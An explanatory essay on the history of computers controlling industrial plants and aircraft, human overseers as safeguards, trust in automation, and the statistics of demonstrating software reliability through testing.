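# Computers that act on the physical world, and when people trust a human or a machine as the safeguard

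## What it means for a computer to act rather than inform

Computer control is the use of a computer to operate physical equipment, such as a valve, a brake or a control surface on a wing. Digital computers did almost none of this in their first years. They calculated and printed results, which people read and acted on. In the 1950s engineers began to wire computers to the equipment, and computers now run refineries, power stations, metro lines and much of an airliner's flight. Such machinery is generally called operational technology. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), published by the US standards institute NIST, defines it as programmable systems that interact with the physical environment, either by detecting changes in it or by causing them.

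Most of these installations kept a human overseer, whose job was to watch the automated system and step in when it failed. Whether the overseer makes the installation safer depends a good deal on where the computer's output goes and how much time the overseer has to correct a failure.

### One reactor under four arrangements

A single piece of equipment can show the difference between acting and informing. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026) describes Reactor 6, a 2,500-gallon steel vessel in which workers at a plant in Louisville, Kentucky, cooked sugar syrup into caramel colouring. Coils on the inside wall carried steam to heat the syrup or water to cool it, and a valve at the top let out gas. Hot sugar decomposes and gives off carbon dioxide and heat, so a batch that gets too hot tends to get hotter.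 A computer operated the reactor's valves, but the reactor could also have run under any of three older arrangements.

In the oldest arrangement, the computer only keeps a log. *Process Computer Control* (Freilich, 1959), a survey by an engineer at the computer maker Burroughs, reports that data loggers came into wide use in the oil and chemical industries in 1954. They turned instrument readings into digital records and scanned them for alarms. A person still reads the temperature, judges it and turns down the steam, so a wrong log entry affects the syrup only if somebody acts on it. The weakness is that the person may not be paying attention. In 2003 another vessel at the Louisville plant had only local gauges, with no alarm and no control system. The operators heating it had other work to do and did not notice the temperature pass its target of 160°F (71°C). The vessel burst and killed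 a worker. Freilich's own complaint was that loggers seldom paid for themselves, because they did not change what the plant produced.

An advisory system goes a step further and calculates useful figures that no gauge shows directly, such as yields, heat balances and rates of catalyst consumption. Freilich called these operating guides. Early in 1956, engineers from DuPont and Burroughs sent about ten measurements from a chemical process at Niagara Falls over a telephone line to a computer in Philadelphia, which calculated the yield and material losses while the process ran. On the caramel reactor, such a computer might recommend 290°F instead of 300°F, and the operator would decide whether to make the change. An error can affect the reactor only if the operator acts on it, and if the computer stops, the plant is no worse off than it was before it had one.

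Under supervisory control, routine changes no longer need the operator's consent. Plants of the 1950s already had analogue controllers, mostly driven by air pressure, each of which held one variable at a target, or set point, by continually adjusting one valve. A supervisory computer changes these set points. The Computer History Museum's *Computers in Control* describes one such installation, at a Texaco refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, in 1959, as closed-loop control. In a closed loop, measurement leads to action, and the action's effect leads to a new measurement, with no person in between. The operator handles unusual situations and can override the computer. If the computer wrongly sets a target of 330°F, the analogue controller works correctly and heats the syrup to 330°F, so an operator who checks only whether the temperature matches its target will notice nothing wrong. The operator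 usually has some time to discover the error, because the processes Freilich had in mind took minutes or hours to respond. If the computer fails outright, the set points stay where they were. Smith (1970), in *Digital Control of Industrial Processes*, gave this as the reason backup was less critical under supervisory control.

Direct digital control removes the separate controller, and the computer's output moves the valve. At each sampling instant *n* the computer subtracts the measured temperature from the set point to get an error, *e*ₙ, and changes the valve opening by an amount Δ*m*ₙ. Without a further term for the error's rate of change, which many installations omitted, Smith's formula is:

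Δ*m*ₙ = *K*(*e*ₙ − *e*ₙ₋₁) + (*KT*/*T*ᵢ)*e*ₙ

*K* sets how strongly the valve responds, *T* is the time between samples, and *T*ᵢ sets how quickly a lingering error moves the valve further. Suppose *T* is 10 seconds, *K* is 2 percentage points of valve opening per degree, and *T*ᵢ is 200 seconds. If the syrup is 4 degrees below its target at one sample and 2 degrees below at the next, the steam valve closes by 3.8 points, reducing the heat before the syrup reaches its target. If the thermometer then fails and reads 200°F while the syrup is at 298°F, the error jumps from 2 degrees to 100. The formula gives a further opening of 206 points, so the valve opens fully at most ten seconds after the fault.

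Kloch and Schoeffler (1964), in *Direct digital control at the threshold*, described a check against false readings. The computer compares each reading with allowable limits, and if the reading falls outside them, it sounds an alarm and returns control to the operator. A false reading of 200°F would still pass if the limits had to be wide enough to allow for warming up from cold. By then, trials and simulations had led to general agreement that flows should be sampled at least every second, pressures every 5 seconds and temperatures every 10. Nobody can review decisions at that rate across the 200 loops of a large plant, so the person's work becomes supplying set points, watching for trouble and taking over.

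Centralising the work also concentrated the risk, because a failed computer could shut down the whole process, whereas a failed analogue controller disabled only one loop. Prospective users therefore wanted the computer to be available 99.95% of the time, which allows about four hours of downtime a year. By 1970, Smith reported, many plants had kept a complete analogue system as backup, which cancelled the hardware savings that had first made direct digital control attractive.

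### What is new when the output reaches an actuator

An actuator is a device that turns a signal into movement, such as the air-driven mechanism that swings a valve open. When a computer's output goes straight to an actuator, nobody considers it before it takes effect. On 12 November 2024, the vent valve on Reactor 6 closed at 2:39 p.m. without any command to do so. A minute later the computer commanded it to open fully, but it stayed shut. Steam kept flowing into the coils because the program was heating the vessel to 300°F and it had not yet reached that temperature. The computer did not cut the steam and turn on the cooling water until 2:47. A person who had to approve each further minute of heating might have connected the shut vent with the open steam valve. That is uncertain, though, because the control room staff were watching the pressure climb and had never seen anything like it.

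Physics sets the deadline in such a case, which engineers call the process safety time. *Process Safety Time*, from the industrial equipment users' association EEMUA, defines it as the period between a failure and the hazardous event if no safety function intervenes. Reactor 6 burst at 2:57, 18 minutes after the valve closed. At T2 Laboratories in Florida in 2007, an operator had a colleague telephone the owners about a cooling problem at 1:23 p.m., and the reactor exploded ten minutes later, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE). A safeguard here is whatever a plant relies on to prevent harm when the main controller fails, whether a person, a simple device or another computer. A trade article, *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety*, describes an alarm at 180°C that leaves an operator two minutes to close a valve by hand. According to the article,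 the plant may count that operator as a safeguard only if testing and training show that people consistently close the valve in time.

The physical effects can't be reversed either. An office can rerun a faulty payroll, but nobody could undo the Louisville explosion, which killed two employees in the control room and threw the reactor's 2,000-pound shell 245 feet into somebody's yard.

A computer that acts can also issue a command that the equipment fails to carry out, a problem that a computer which only informs does not have. The plant recorded what the computer had commanded the vent valve to do but not the valve's actual position, so investigators had to use video footage and readings from other equipment to work out that it was shut. The accident is poor evidence against computers as such, because the U.S. Chemical Safety Board could not establish why the valve failed and attributed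 the explosion to an emergency relief system that would have had to be four times larger to save the vessel. The 2003 explosion at the same site happened with people doing all the watching.

A person who must approve each action, like the operator of an advisory system, is *in the loop*. Under supervisory and direct digital control, the person is usually *on the loop*, meaning that the system acts and the person may intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervention to reduce risk, and separates two of the tasks it can involve. In a handover, the person takes charge when the system fails or reaches the limit of what it can handle, as Kloch and Schoeffler's alarm prompts them to do. In error detection, the system carries on as normal and the person has to notice that it is wrong, as with the thermometer stuck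 at a plausible 200°F.

Both tasks require that the overseer understand the situation and be able to change it. At 2:53 p.m. a maintenance technician went up to Reactor 6 with a wrench and tried to turn the valve, but it would not move. No one at the plant knew that the sugar could react so violently. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means. The one useful thing the staff could still do was leave. The plant's procedures required evacuation at those pressures and temperatures, but its training had not made clear why, and the staff stayed to find the fault.

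### When advice becomes control

Whether a computer advises or acts depends on how the operator uses it as well as on how it is wired. Freilich wrote that an advisory system closes the loop "through the operator". If the operator enters every recommended temperature within a minute, month after month, the computer's calculation determines the steam valve's position, and the only difference from supervisory control is a delay of up to a minute.

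Constant agreement does not prove that this has happened, because the advice may all have been good. A long run of good recommendations gives very little information about what the operator would do with a bad one. Recommendations are also hard to check. Operating guides were attractive because they provided quantities that nobody could previously calculate while the process ran, so an operator who doubts one can do little more than judge whether it is roughly plausible. Complacency and automation bias make matters worse. Complacency is checking a system less often than its failure rate warrants. Automation bias is following an automated cue despite other evidence, or missing a problem that other evidence shows because no cue came.

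Some plants made the change openly. Freilich noted that some advisory installations could already adjust the set points themselves, and would do so once the plant had the data and enough "operating confidence". That confidence presumably came largely from watching operators follow the advice without mishap. If the operators had followed it without checking, their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

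### Whether stopping is safe

A fail-safe system ends up in a harmless state when it fails. Railway air brakes are the standard example. Pressure in a pipe along the train holds the brakes off, so a burst hose or a parted coupling applies them and stops the train. Aircraft in flight have no such state. An automatic landing system guiding an airliner down through fog must be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps working after a fault. Designers therefore fit several computers that calculate the same commands, and the system disconnects any that disagrees with the rest.

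A chemical reactor doesn't fit either description neatly. Smith reported that designers normally arranged for a computer's outputs to stay at their last valid values if it failed. That does little harm to a steady process, but if a steam valve stays open on a batch of reacting sugar, the steam keeps heating it. A fail-safe design protects only against the failures its designer had in mind. The vent valve on Reactor 6 was fail-safe, with springs to open it if the compressed air failed, but it still stuck shut.

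The distinction matters because it determines how quickly the overseer must respond. A person can take an hour to find out why a train stopped itself, but if an aircraft's automation disengages close to the ground, a person or another computer has to take over at once. Choosing which of them should be the safeguard is hardest in such cases.

### Trust, reliance and lag

In their research review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trust is the attitude that a system will help a person achieve some goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. It rests on beliefs about the system, such as how often it fails, but Lee and See distinguish it from those beliefs. Reliance is leaving a job to the system. The two often go together, but an operator may trust an automatic controller and not have time to switch it on. An overworked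 operator may also leave the job to a controller he doubts. Surveys of how much people trust a machine are therefore weak evidence of how they use it.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See call too much trust overtrust and too little trust distrust, and they say trust should also vary with the function and situation. For example, a reactor controller might be excellent on ordinary batches and useless when its thermometer fails. An operator who trusted it moderately in both cases would trust it too little on ordinary batches and too much when the thermometer failed.

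The claim that trust in automated control lags behind capability can mean three different things:

- **Undemonstrated reliability.** The controller is good enough, but nobody has yet shown it. Holding back is then reasonable, and the remedy is more testing, if enough testing is feasible.
- **Refusal.** The demonstration exists and people still will not rely on the machine. Lee and See mention paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost some of the benefit, although a rejection counts as lag only if the controllers had proved themselves.
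- **Prohibition.** Operators or customers would hand the job over, and a law, a licence or a standard requires a person to keep it.

These cases look alike from outside, because in each a capable machine is idle and a person is at the controls. Only refusal is clearly a failure of trust. Prohibition may also be one, if the people who wrote the rule distrusted the machine without good reason, or it may reflect sound judgement about what nobody has demonstrated yet.

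People can also trust a machine too much. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. People can rely on a machine before anyone has shown that it is reliable, or keep relying on it in conditions that no test covered, and rules can permit both. The same operator may trust one machine too little and too much at different times, overriding it on routine work that it does well and failing to intervene when its sensor fails.

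## How digital computers took over physical control

### Recording before control

In 1950 companies such as Foxboro, Taylor and Leeds & Northrup already sold controllers to industry and knew its plants well. *Control and the Digital Computer* (Bennett, 2002) describes how they took up digital equipment for recording and display because they wanted cheaper ways to record a growing number of instrument readings. They did not at first see digital computers as a new kind of controller.

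Their customers were suspicious of electronics in general. Vacuum tubes failed often, and electrical equipment could start a fire in a petrochemical plant. The insurer Metropolitan Life reported that its UNIVAC computer was available 81% of the time, which was very high for the early 1950s. A plant running day and night would have been without a computer for more than four hours a day at that rate. The computers in SAGE, the US air defence network, were down for only about four hours a year. Kloch and Schoeffler reported that process companies wanted the same availability in 1964. But each SAGE computer contained 58,000 tubes, cost $30 million and was reliable partly because it had a duplicate machine.

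Military money also paid for early work on control. In 1954 the Hughes Aircraft Company used an airborne digital computer to adjust an automatic pilot, an experiment that Bennett lists as the first supervisory control by a digital computer. Three years later Grabbe, an engineer at the missile contractor Ramo-Wooldridge, which hoped to sell computers to industry, described the Hughes machine to an audience from the process industries. In the talk, *Some Recent Developments in Digital Control Systems* (1957), Grabbe complained that few companies would risk a trial and that they usually objected to the cost and unreliability of computers. Grabbe replied that computers were already far more reliable than human operators, but gave no failure rates for either.

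Phister and Grabbe (1957), in *Fitting the Digital Computer Into Process Control*, again called the industry's move to computers slow, considering how much groundwork other fields had done. Grabbe's own talk suggests that companies were held back by a lack of suitable machines rather than a lack of trust. He conceded that a great deterrent was the absence of any computer designed for process control, and said Ramo-Wooldridge hoped to finish one that autumn.

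The first computer in an industrial plant went live in September 1958 at a Louisiana Power & Light station in Sterling, Louisiana. It only monitored the plant and recorded data.

### Set points at Port Arthur and Luling

In March 1959, Texaco's refinery at Port Arthur, Texas, put a unit that turned propylene into gasoline under closed-loop control by Ramo-Wooldridge's new RW-300 computer. The computer took in 103 measurements and had 14 outputs. Only five of these acted directly, by adjusting the valves feeding the reactors. The other nine changed the set points of analogue controllers. Pitt, in *Taking a Look Back at Control*, reports that the share of propylene converted rose from 80% to 91% and that the computer paid for itself in less than three years.

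*How To Plan Computer Control* (Phister, 1959), a guide for customers by Ramo-Wooldridge's director of engineering, explained the preference for set points. The existing air-driven controllers dealt with rapid disturbances and were there to fall back on. The guide also set out how to hand over control in stages. For the first weeks, the computer only read the instruments, so that engineers could find wiring faults. It then ran for days or weeks as an advisory system, an arrangement engineers later used for data-centre cooling. Engineers also fed it false readings to simulate emergencies. They connected its outputs to the controllers, one at a time, only when everyone was confident.

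An operator took over whenever the computer failed. Phister expected this to happen "every couple of months or so", and warned that operators would need regular drills to keep up the skill. Maintaining the human backup therefore took continuing effort from the beginning, because operators got less practice as the computer became more reliable.

Monsanto's ammonia plant at Luling, Louisiana, shows why a company might accept that cost. The plant's output depended on how much gas its compressors could handle, which changed with the weather. *On Stream Computers*, a 1963 article by Laspe, another engineer at the supplier, quotes Monsanto as saying that operators made large changes in throughput only several times a shift. The computer adjusted it every eight minutes, or about 60 times in an eight-hour shift. Monsanto also wanted the computer to act as a safeguard by cutting the flow of raw materials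 at once if a compressor stopped. Monsanto's log sheets showed steadier temperatures and gas compositions than even the best operator achieved, but the company did not disclose the financial results.

Supervisory computers did not always stay in charge. In Richardson's memoir, *We've Heard of ROLMs; But What the Heck is a Dual-ROLM?*, an engineer who joined International Paper in 1975 recalls being "a bit spooked" by controller knobs that turned by themselves as an IBM computer changed the set points. Yet the engineer often found the mills running by hand, and the computers ended up as little more than data collectors. The memoir gives no reason. The operators may have been switching off routines that worked, which would be the kind of refusal relevant to the lag, or the routines may have coped badly with a real paper mill, in which case the operators were right. Richardson says some of the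 optimising routines were successful, which is slight evidence of refusal, but this is one person's memory of one company.

### Direct control with an analogue controller standing by

In 1959, Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) began work on a plant under full direct digital control with the British electrical company Ferranti, whose Argus computer also controlled the launch of Bloodhound anti-aircraft missiles. In a brochure, Ferranti offered supervision of plant controls "or even the direct control of the plant". Engineers programmed the Argus by pushing magnetic pegs into a board, one for each binary 1. The computer went live in November 1962 at ICI's soda ash works in Fleetwood, Lancashire, with 224 inputs and 98 control loops, and ran for three years. In *Ferranti Ltd. and minicomputers* (Lavington, 2015), a former Ferranti engineer recalls that the installation was experimental and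 lasted until the plant closed.

Monsanto had put a computer in control of plant equipment before ICI did, on a smaller scale. Its engineers heard about ICI's project in 1961 and responded by arranging a quick trial at an ethylene plant in Texas City, which began in March 1962 and lasted three months. According to Kloch and Schoeffler, an RW-300 computer controlled ten loops on a distillation column and sampled each of them once a second. All ten responded at least as well as they had under analogue controllers, and most responded faster and more smoothly. The trial was good evidence that a computer could regulate a column, but it was too short and too small to give more than a little evidence of how often the computer would break down over years of service.

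Early users guarded against computer breakdowns by keeping analogue controllers on their most important loops. Bennett describes how manufacturers modified electronic controllers to take over automatically. If the computer sent no update within a set time, the controller began regulating the valve itself, without anyone having to notice the failure or flip a switch. This worked well when the computer stopped, but a person or a separate check still had to catch wrong values that arrived on time.

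This backup was popular partly because customers distrusted computers, but also because instrument makers promoted it strongly. With it, a plant that bought a computer went on buying analogue controllers too. Bennett notes that the instrument makers also devised programming languages that let engineers set up a computer as if it were an analogue system.

Some of the distrust was well founded, though. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, International Paper tried direct digital control with a minicomputer meant for offices and laboratories. Vibration in the mills shook its circuit boards loose, and chemicals in the air corroded its connectors. When the computer failed, the mill added an extra operator to the shift and waited for an engineer to bring a paper tape and reload it, which meant a four-hour drive to the mill at Panama City, Florida. Richardson writes that no mill with this machine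 was going to give up its manual or analogue backup.

### Relays, small computers and a mill without manual controls

The change was less worrying in car factories, because computers there took over work done by relays, not people. By the 1960s cabinets of relays ran much of the machinery, and a new car model essentially meant rebuilding the cabinet. In 1968 General Motors asked suppliers for a replacement. Richard Morley won the contract with what became the programmable logic controller, a small, rugged computer that runs a single program linking inputs to outputs, which act directly on the machine. Electricians could program it with the same kind of diagram they already used for relays, so the people responsible for the machinery could still read its logic.

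A factory could use many of these controllers, each running one part of the factory, and find faults more easily than in the old cabinets. In 1975 Yokogawa introduced what it called a distributed control system for process plants, whose operators were wary of depending on one computer. In this system, the computer again adjusted independent controllers. Pitt writes that as microprocessors became cheaper, manufacturers could afford to include spare ones.

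International Paper bought computers built to military standards and used them to back each other up. At Natchez, Mississippi, where it first did this, one computer could take over some of another's work. For an expansion at Texarkana, Texas, which the company decided on in 1976, engineers gave two computers identical programs so that either could run all the vessels that cooked wood chips into pulp. They also specified something outside both computers to determine which was in control, because conflicting commands to the same valves would have been dangerous. The engineers estimated that a handover had to take less than a quarter of a second to avoid disturbing the process, so each computer ran its handover program every 20 milliseconds.

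In 1981 the company opened a mill at Mansfield, Louisiana, with no backup manual controls. "Either the computers ran or the mill shut down", Richardson writes. The company now relied on computers instead of manual controls, but it could still shut the mill down as a last safeguard, and stopping a paper mill mostly loses money. The spare computer ran the same program, so it protected against hardware failures but not programming errors. Relying on software alone is much more dangerous when the software itself can cause harm, as it did in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine.

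### The F-8 and the end of the control cable

In a conventional aircraft, cables and rods connect the pilot's stick to the control surfaces or their hydraulics. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the stick produces an electrical signal, and usually a computer combines it with sensor readings to calculate how far each surface should move. Engineers had built analogue versions before NASA flew a digital one on 25 May 1972. According to *Computers Take Flight* (Tomayko, 2000), NASA's engineers first favoured analogue computers too, and switched to digital partly to avoid competing with an Air Force project. When they could not find a reliable digital computer that would fit in an aircraft, Neil Armstrong, by then a NASA official, told them, "I just went to the moon with one." They converted an F-8 fighter using a guidance computer from the Apollo programme.

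The Air Force kept the mechanical controls on the F-4 it was converting, and on the first flight the pilot took off with them and switched to the electronic system in the air. NASA's team removed all the mechanical controls from its converted F-8 before it first flew, although no one had yet shown that the computer was reliable. They wanted to learn how to make it reliable, and they thought a mechanical backup would let them avoid the problems they most needed to solve. Deets, one of the project's engineers, writes in *Design and Development Experience with a Digital Fly-by-Wire Control System* that the lack of a backup forced the designers to establish as much confidence in the software as future aircraft would need.

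NASA kept three analogue electronic channels on the F-8 as a backup to its single digital computer. These channels tracked the computer's output so that the control surfaces would not jump if the backup took over. The digital system sent each command to two hydraulic valves, one that moved the surface and one that served as a check. If their pressures differed, a comparator switched control to the analogue channels. The pilot could also switch over with a paddle on the stick. The backup could be simple because the F-8 handled acceptably in an emergency without a computer's corrections.

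Designers made later aircraft such as the F-117A and the X-29 unstable on purpose. The caption to NASA's *F-8 DFBW in flight* states that such aircraft would be impossible for human pilots to fly if the computers failed. A pilot may oversee the mission and the engines, but only additional computers can serve as the safeguard for the computer that keeps the aircraft stable.

Using several computers brings back the problem of shared mistakes. From its second phase, the F-8 carried three digital computers running identical software, so one defect could have disabled them all. Tomayko estimates that half of software changes introduce new defects. NASA therefore kept the analogue backup, and in 1984 and 1985 tested whether a small, separate program inside the same three computers could replace the backup. Over six flights, the aircraft switched to this program 22 times and flew on it for almost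 four hours. The trial showed that the switch worked in flight, but the engineers had triggered it each time with a fault they had chosen, and an unforeseen defect might not have set off the same alarms.

Airbus dealt with shared defects by making its computers different. The A320, which entered service in 1988, was the first airliner with digital fly-by-wire controls. It has two separate control systems from different manufacturers. One of them contains two kinds of computer, designed by teams in Paris and Toulouse that had no contact during the work, and programmers used several languages. Either system can fly the aircraft if the other fails completely, and the rudder kept its mechanical connection. Boeing's 777 followed in the 1990s with three sets of three computers, each set containing three different makes of processor.

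The computer scientist John Rushby doubted that this was enough. In 1993 he told the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that nobody could show that complex software would fail only about once in a billion hours. He suggested that airliners should probably keep "stout cables" between the pilot's controls and the control surfaces. Tomayko answers that digital flight control had by then worked reliably for decades. Both claims can be true, because decades of reliable service do not show that anyone could have established the failure rate in advance.

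### Whether a pilot can override the limits

Once a computer sits between the pilot and the control surfaces, it can block the pilot's commands. Every aircraft has a flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it can fly safely. In normal operation, an Airbus's computers prevent the pilot from leaving it. Airways describes Boeing's approach as "command, don't constrain". As a 777 nears a limit, warnings sound and the controls become heavier, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can exceed it.

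The disagreement is clearest when an airliner is about to hit a hillside. The pull-up limit is 2.5 g, or two and a half times the force of gravity. On an Airbus, the pilot can pull the stick all the way back at once, and the computer keeps the aircraft within the limit. On a 777, the pilot has to judge how hard to pull, but can exceed 2.5 g if nothing less will clear the ground. Aviation Today (1999) quotes Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot at the Air Line Pilots Association, as saying that a load above 3.8 g may damage an aircraft's structure, but less than hitting the ground would.

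Rogers's argument has some merit for structural loads, because there is some strength in reserve between 2.5 and 3.8 g. It does not apply to the limit that prevents a stall, because pulling harder when the wing is stalling reduces lift. Even for structural loads, the choice depends on how often a pilot needs the extra strength compared with how often a startled pilot would pull too hard or hold back too much.

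Accident figures do not establish whether hard limits are safer than soft ones. Airbus (2023) states that the latest generations of aircraft with envelope protection have 89% fewer accidents in which the crew loses control in flight, but it names the 777 and 787, which have soft limits, among those aircraft. Airbus also has an interest in the figure, and newer aircraft differ from older ones in many other ways.

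Failures can also remove hard limits. SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws* explains that an Airbus has a normal mode, an alternate mode and a direct mode, with a mechanical backup, and that failures of computers, sensors or hydraulics can move it from normal mode to one of the others. Airbus says the protections survive any single failure but that certain multiple failures remove some or all of them. The pilot therefore gets full authority, and full responsibility for staying inside the envelope, when several things have already gone wrong. Hard and soft limits both depend on correct sensor readings, and a computer acting on a false reading can push an aircraft towards disaster, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX.

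### Which jobs went first, and which backups stayed

Companies generally first gave computers the jobs in which a failure would do least harm. Computers recorded data before they adjusted set points, and most plants that moved on to direct control kept a backup for the computer. The same preference appears in aviation. Tomayko reports that digital engine controls spread faster than digital flight controls, and that regulators liked them partly because every jet airliner has at least two engines. Technical difficulty explains the order less well. Hughes had a digital computer adjusting an autopilot five years before Port Arthur, but no airliner with digital flight controls carried passengers until 1988.

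Much of that 34-year wait was for technology, since even in the late 1960s hardly any computer was small and reliable enough for flight control. The 16 years after the F-8's first flight look more like a lag in adoption, and Calvin Jarvis, one of the project's leaders, blamed the regulator for some of it. He noted in 1978 that the FAA had 50 test pilots, of whom about 30 knew anything about digital systems and about 10 could read a block diagram. Jarvis was an advocate writing privately, but his note suggests that part of the delay came from a shortage of people able to judge the evidence rather than from distrust, and more test flights would not have fixed that shortage.

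Engineers usually removed a backup only after they had installed another. The F-8 flew without control cables from its first flight but kept its analogue channels. International Paper gave up manual controls in 1981, some 22 years after Port Arthur, once a second computer could do everything the first one did. Airbus kept mechanical control of the rudder on the A320, even though the aircraft had two complete sets of computers.

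The evidence for this pattern comes disproportionately from installations that worked. Phister, Grabbe and Laspe all worked for the company selling the RW-300, and companies seldom publish papers about computers that were switched off. Laspe's figure of 159 process computers by May 1962 counts sales, and several of the machines in the accompanying list were only loggers. Bennett puts the number of computers in industrial control by 1965 at over 1,000, while Pitt gives 400 for the United States and 54 for Britain. Some details of even the famous cases are uncertain. Pitt gives Fleetwood 209 inputs and 90 valves, and the Computer History Museum places Monsanto's Texas trial in Louisiana. International Paper's return to manual running is on record because one engineer wrote a memoir, and none of these histories includes a count of other plants that did the same.

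## Calculations of what testing can prove and what a human backup adds

A short calculation supports John Rushby's 1993 warning that nobody could show complex software would fail only about once in a billion hours. Similar arithmetic shows when a person watching the software makes an installation safer or more dangerous.

### The rule of three

Suppose a controller has the same small chance, *λ*, of failing in every hour. The probability that it runs for *n* hours without failing is then about e^(−*λn*). A tester who has seen no failures in *n* hours can ask how high *λ* could be before such a clean result became unlikely. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%:

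e^(−*λn*) = 0.05, so *λn* = ln 20 ≈ 3 and *λ* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, a tester who runs the controller for *n* hours without a failure can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than 3/*n* times per hour. After 1,000 hours, the bound is 3 failures per 1,000 hours. If the true rate were higher, at most one such test in 20 would end without a failure. A single failure during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

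The usual target for an airliner's critical systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years for one unit. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even meeting this target leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Their figure implies about 100 million flying hours for the fleet. If all of those hours passed without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would still be 30 times higher than the target. Decades of good service, which Tomayko offered as an answer to Rushby, are therefore evidence of a low failure rate but can't establish one this low.

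Testing many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a failure. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), who worked at NASA, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear. They thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten copies, which would raise the average wait to 114,000 years.

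Engineers can also test faster than real time if the system rarely has to handle an input. Butler and Finelli assumed that each test took a tenth of a second. At that rate, a flight controller that handles ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing, but a system that handles one input a month would need 16 days. They warned that this was optimistic, because slower systems usually take longer to process each input and the tester also has to check each answer.

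Many safeguards are easier to test than the controllers they protect against. An emergency shutdown system acts only when something else has gone wrong, so engineers count its failures per demand rather than per hour. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines never allowed a claim that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure would support that figure.

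These calculations assume that the test resembles actual use. A thousand ordinary batches in a caramel reactor give a useful bound for ordinary batches, but they provide almost no evidence about how the controller behaves when its thermometer sticks.

### Miles without a death

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

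That is the minimum, since it assumes no deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the cars killed people 20% less often than human drivers do, a test of about 5 billion miles would have an even chance of detecting the improvement. Raising the chance to 80% would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. The required mileage grows as the two death rates get closer, so the test is hardest when people are most likely to disagree about which driver is safer.

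Lesser harms are much easier to measure because they are more common. Reported crashes happened 190 times per 100 million miles. Driving 1.6 million miles without one would be enough evidence that the fleet matches that rate, and it could drive that far in a month. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) put the distance driven by Waymo's cars at more than 20 million miles, enough at the time to draw some conclusions about crashes but very few about deaths. A good crash record is some evidence about deaths too, but a car that is excellent at avoiding minor crashes in traffic could still have a rare fault at high speed.

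Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test-driving the cars before putting them on sale. At RAND's pace, a fleet of 10,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in under seven weeks, but a fleet that size is more or less a commercial service, and the public would bear the risk while developers gathered the evidence. Kalra and Paddock therefore recommended pilot programmes and regulations that officials would revise as they learned more.

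### Why a software change weakens earlier evidence

The rule of three applies to a controller that stays the same. When engineers change its software, they may remove one fault and introduce another, and the hours it ran before the change are no evidence that the new fault is absent. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much damage a bad repair can do. The only direct way to rule out such damage is to run the repaired software for a long time.

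Repairs also bring less and less benefit. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so engineers fix those early, and later testing finds faults that cause failures less often. In data that Littlewood and Strigini cite from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Removing such a fault barely improves reliability, and the repair may add a worse one. In some large systems, the next repair eventually becomes as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

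Butler and Finelli fitted a line to the falling failure rate of an experimental program from which researchers had removed six bugs, one after another. If the trend continued, researchers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Frequent software updates make the problem worse for driverless cars. If RAND's fleet of 100 cars received new software every month, each version would drive about 1.8 million miles. If no one died in those miles, the rule of three would give an upper bound on that version's death rate of about 164 per 100 million miles, 150 times the human rate.

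Discarding all the miles driven before an update is too strict, though. Most updates leave most of the software unchanged, and correcting a spelling mistake on the passenger's screen doesn't make the car's braking record worthless. It is hard to know how much of the record to keep. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites a method for carrying evidence across a change. The method starts with some confidence that the software has no faults, and that confidence has to come from somewhere other than the test.

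### Starting with some confidence

Before engineers test a controller, they usually know who built it, how complicated it is and how similar designs have performed. Bayesian statistics lets them express this knowledge as a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and then update those probabilities with the test results.

Littlewood and Strigini's formula for the probability that a system runs for another *t* hours, after *t*₀ hours without a failure, is:

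((*b* + *t*₀) / (*b* + *t*₀ + *t*))^*a*

The numbers *a* and *b* describe what the observer believed beforehand. For an observer with no prior knowledge, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. If *a* stays at 1, *b* works like hours of failure-free running credited to the system in advance. If a customer wants an even chance of a million hours without a failure but will test for only 1,000, *b* has to be 999,000, which means the customer must already believe almost everything the test was meant to show.

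A supplier might try to justify that belief with its past successes. If a method has worked on all *n* previous projects, and the observer began with no opinion of it, the expected chance that it works on the next one is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, which is far too low to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. The calculation also depends on the new project resembling the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

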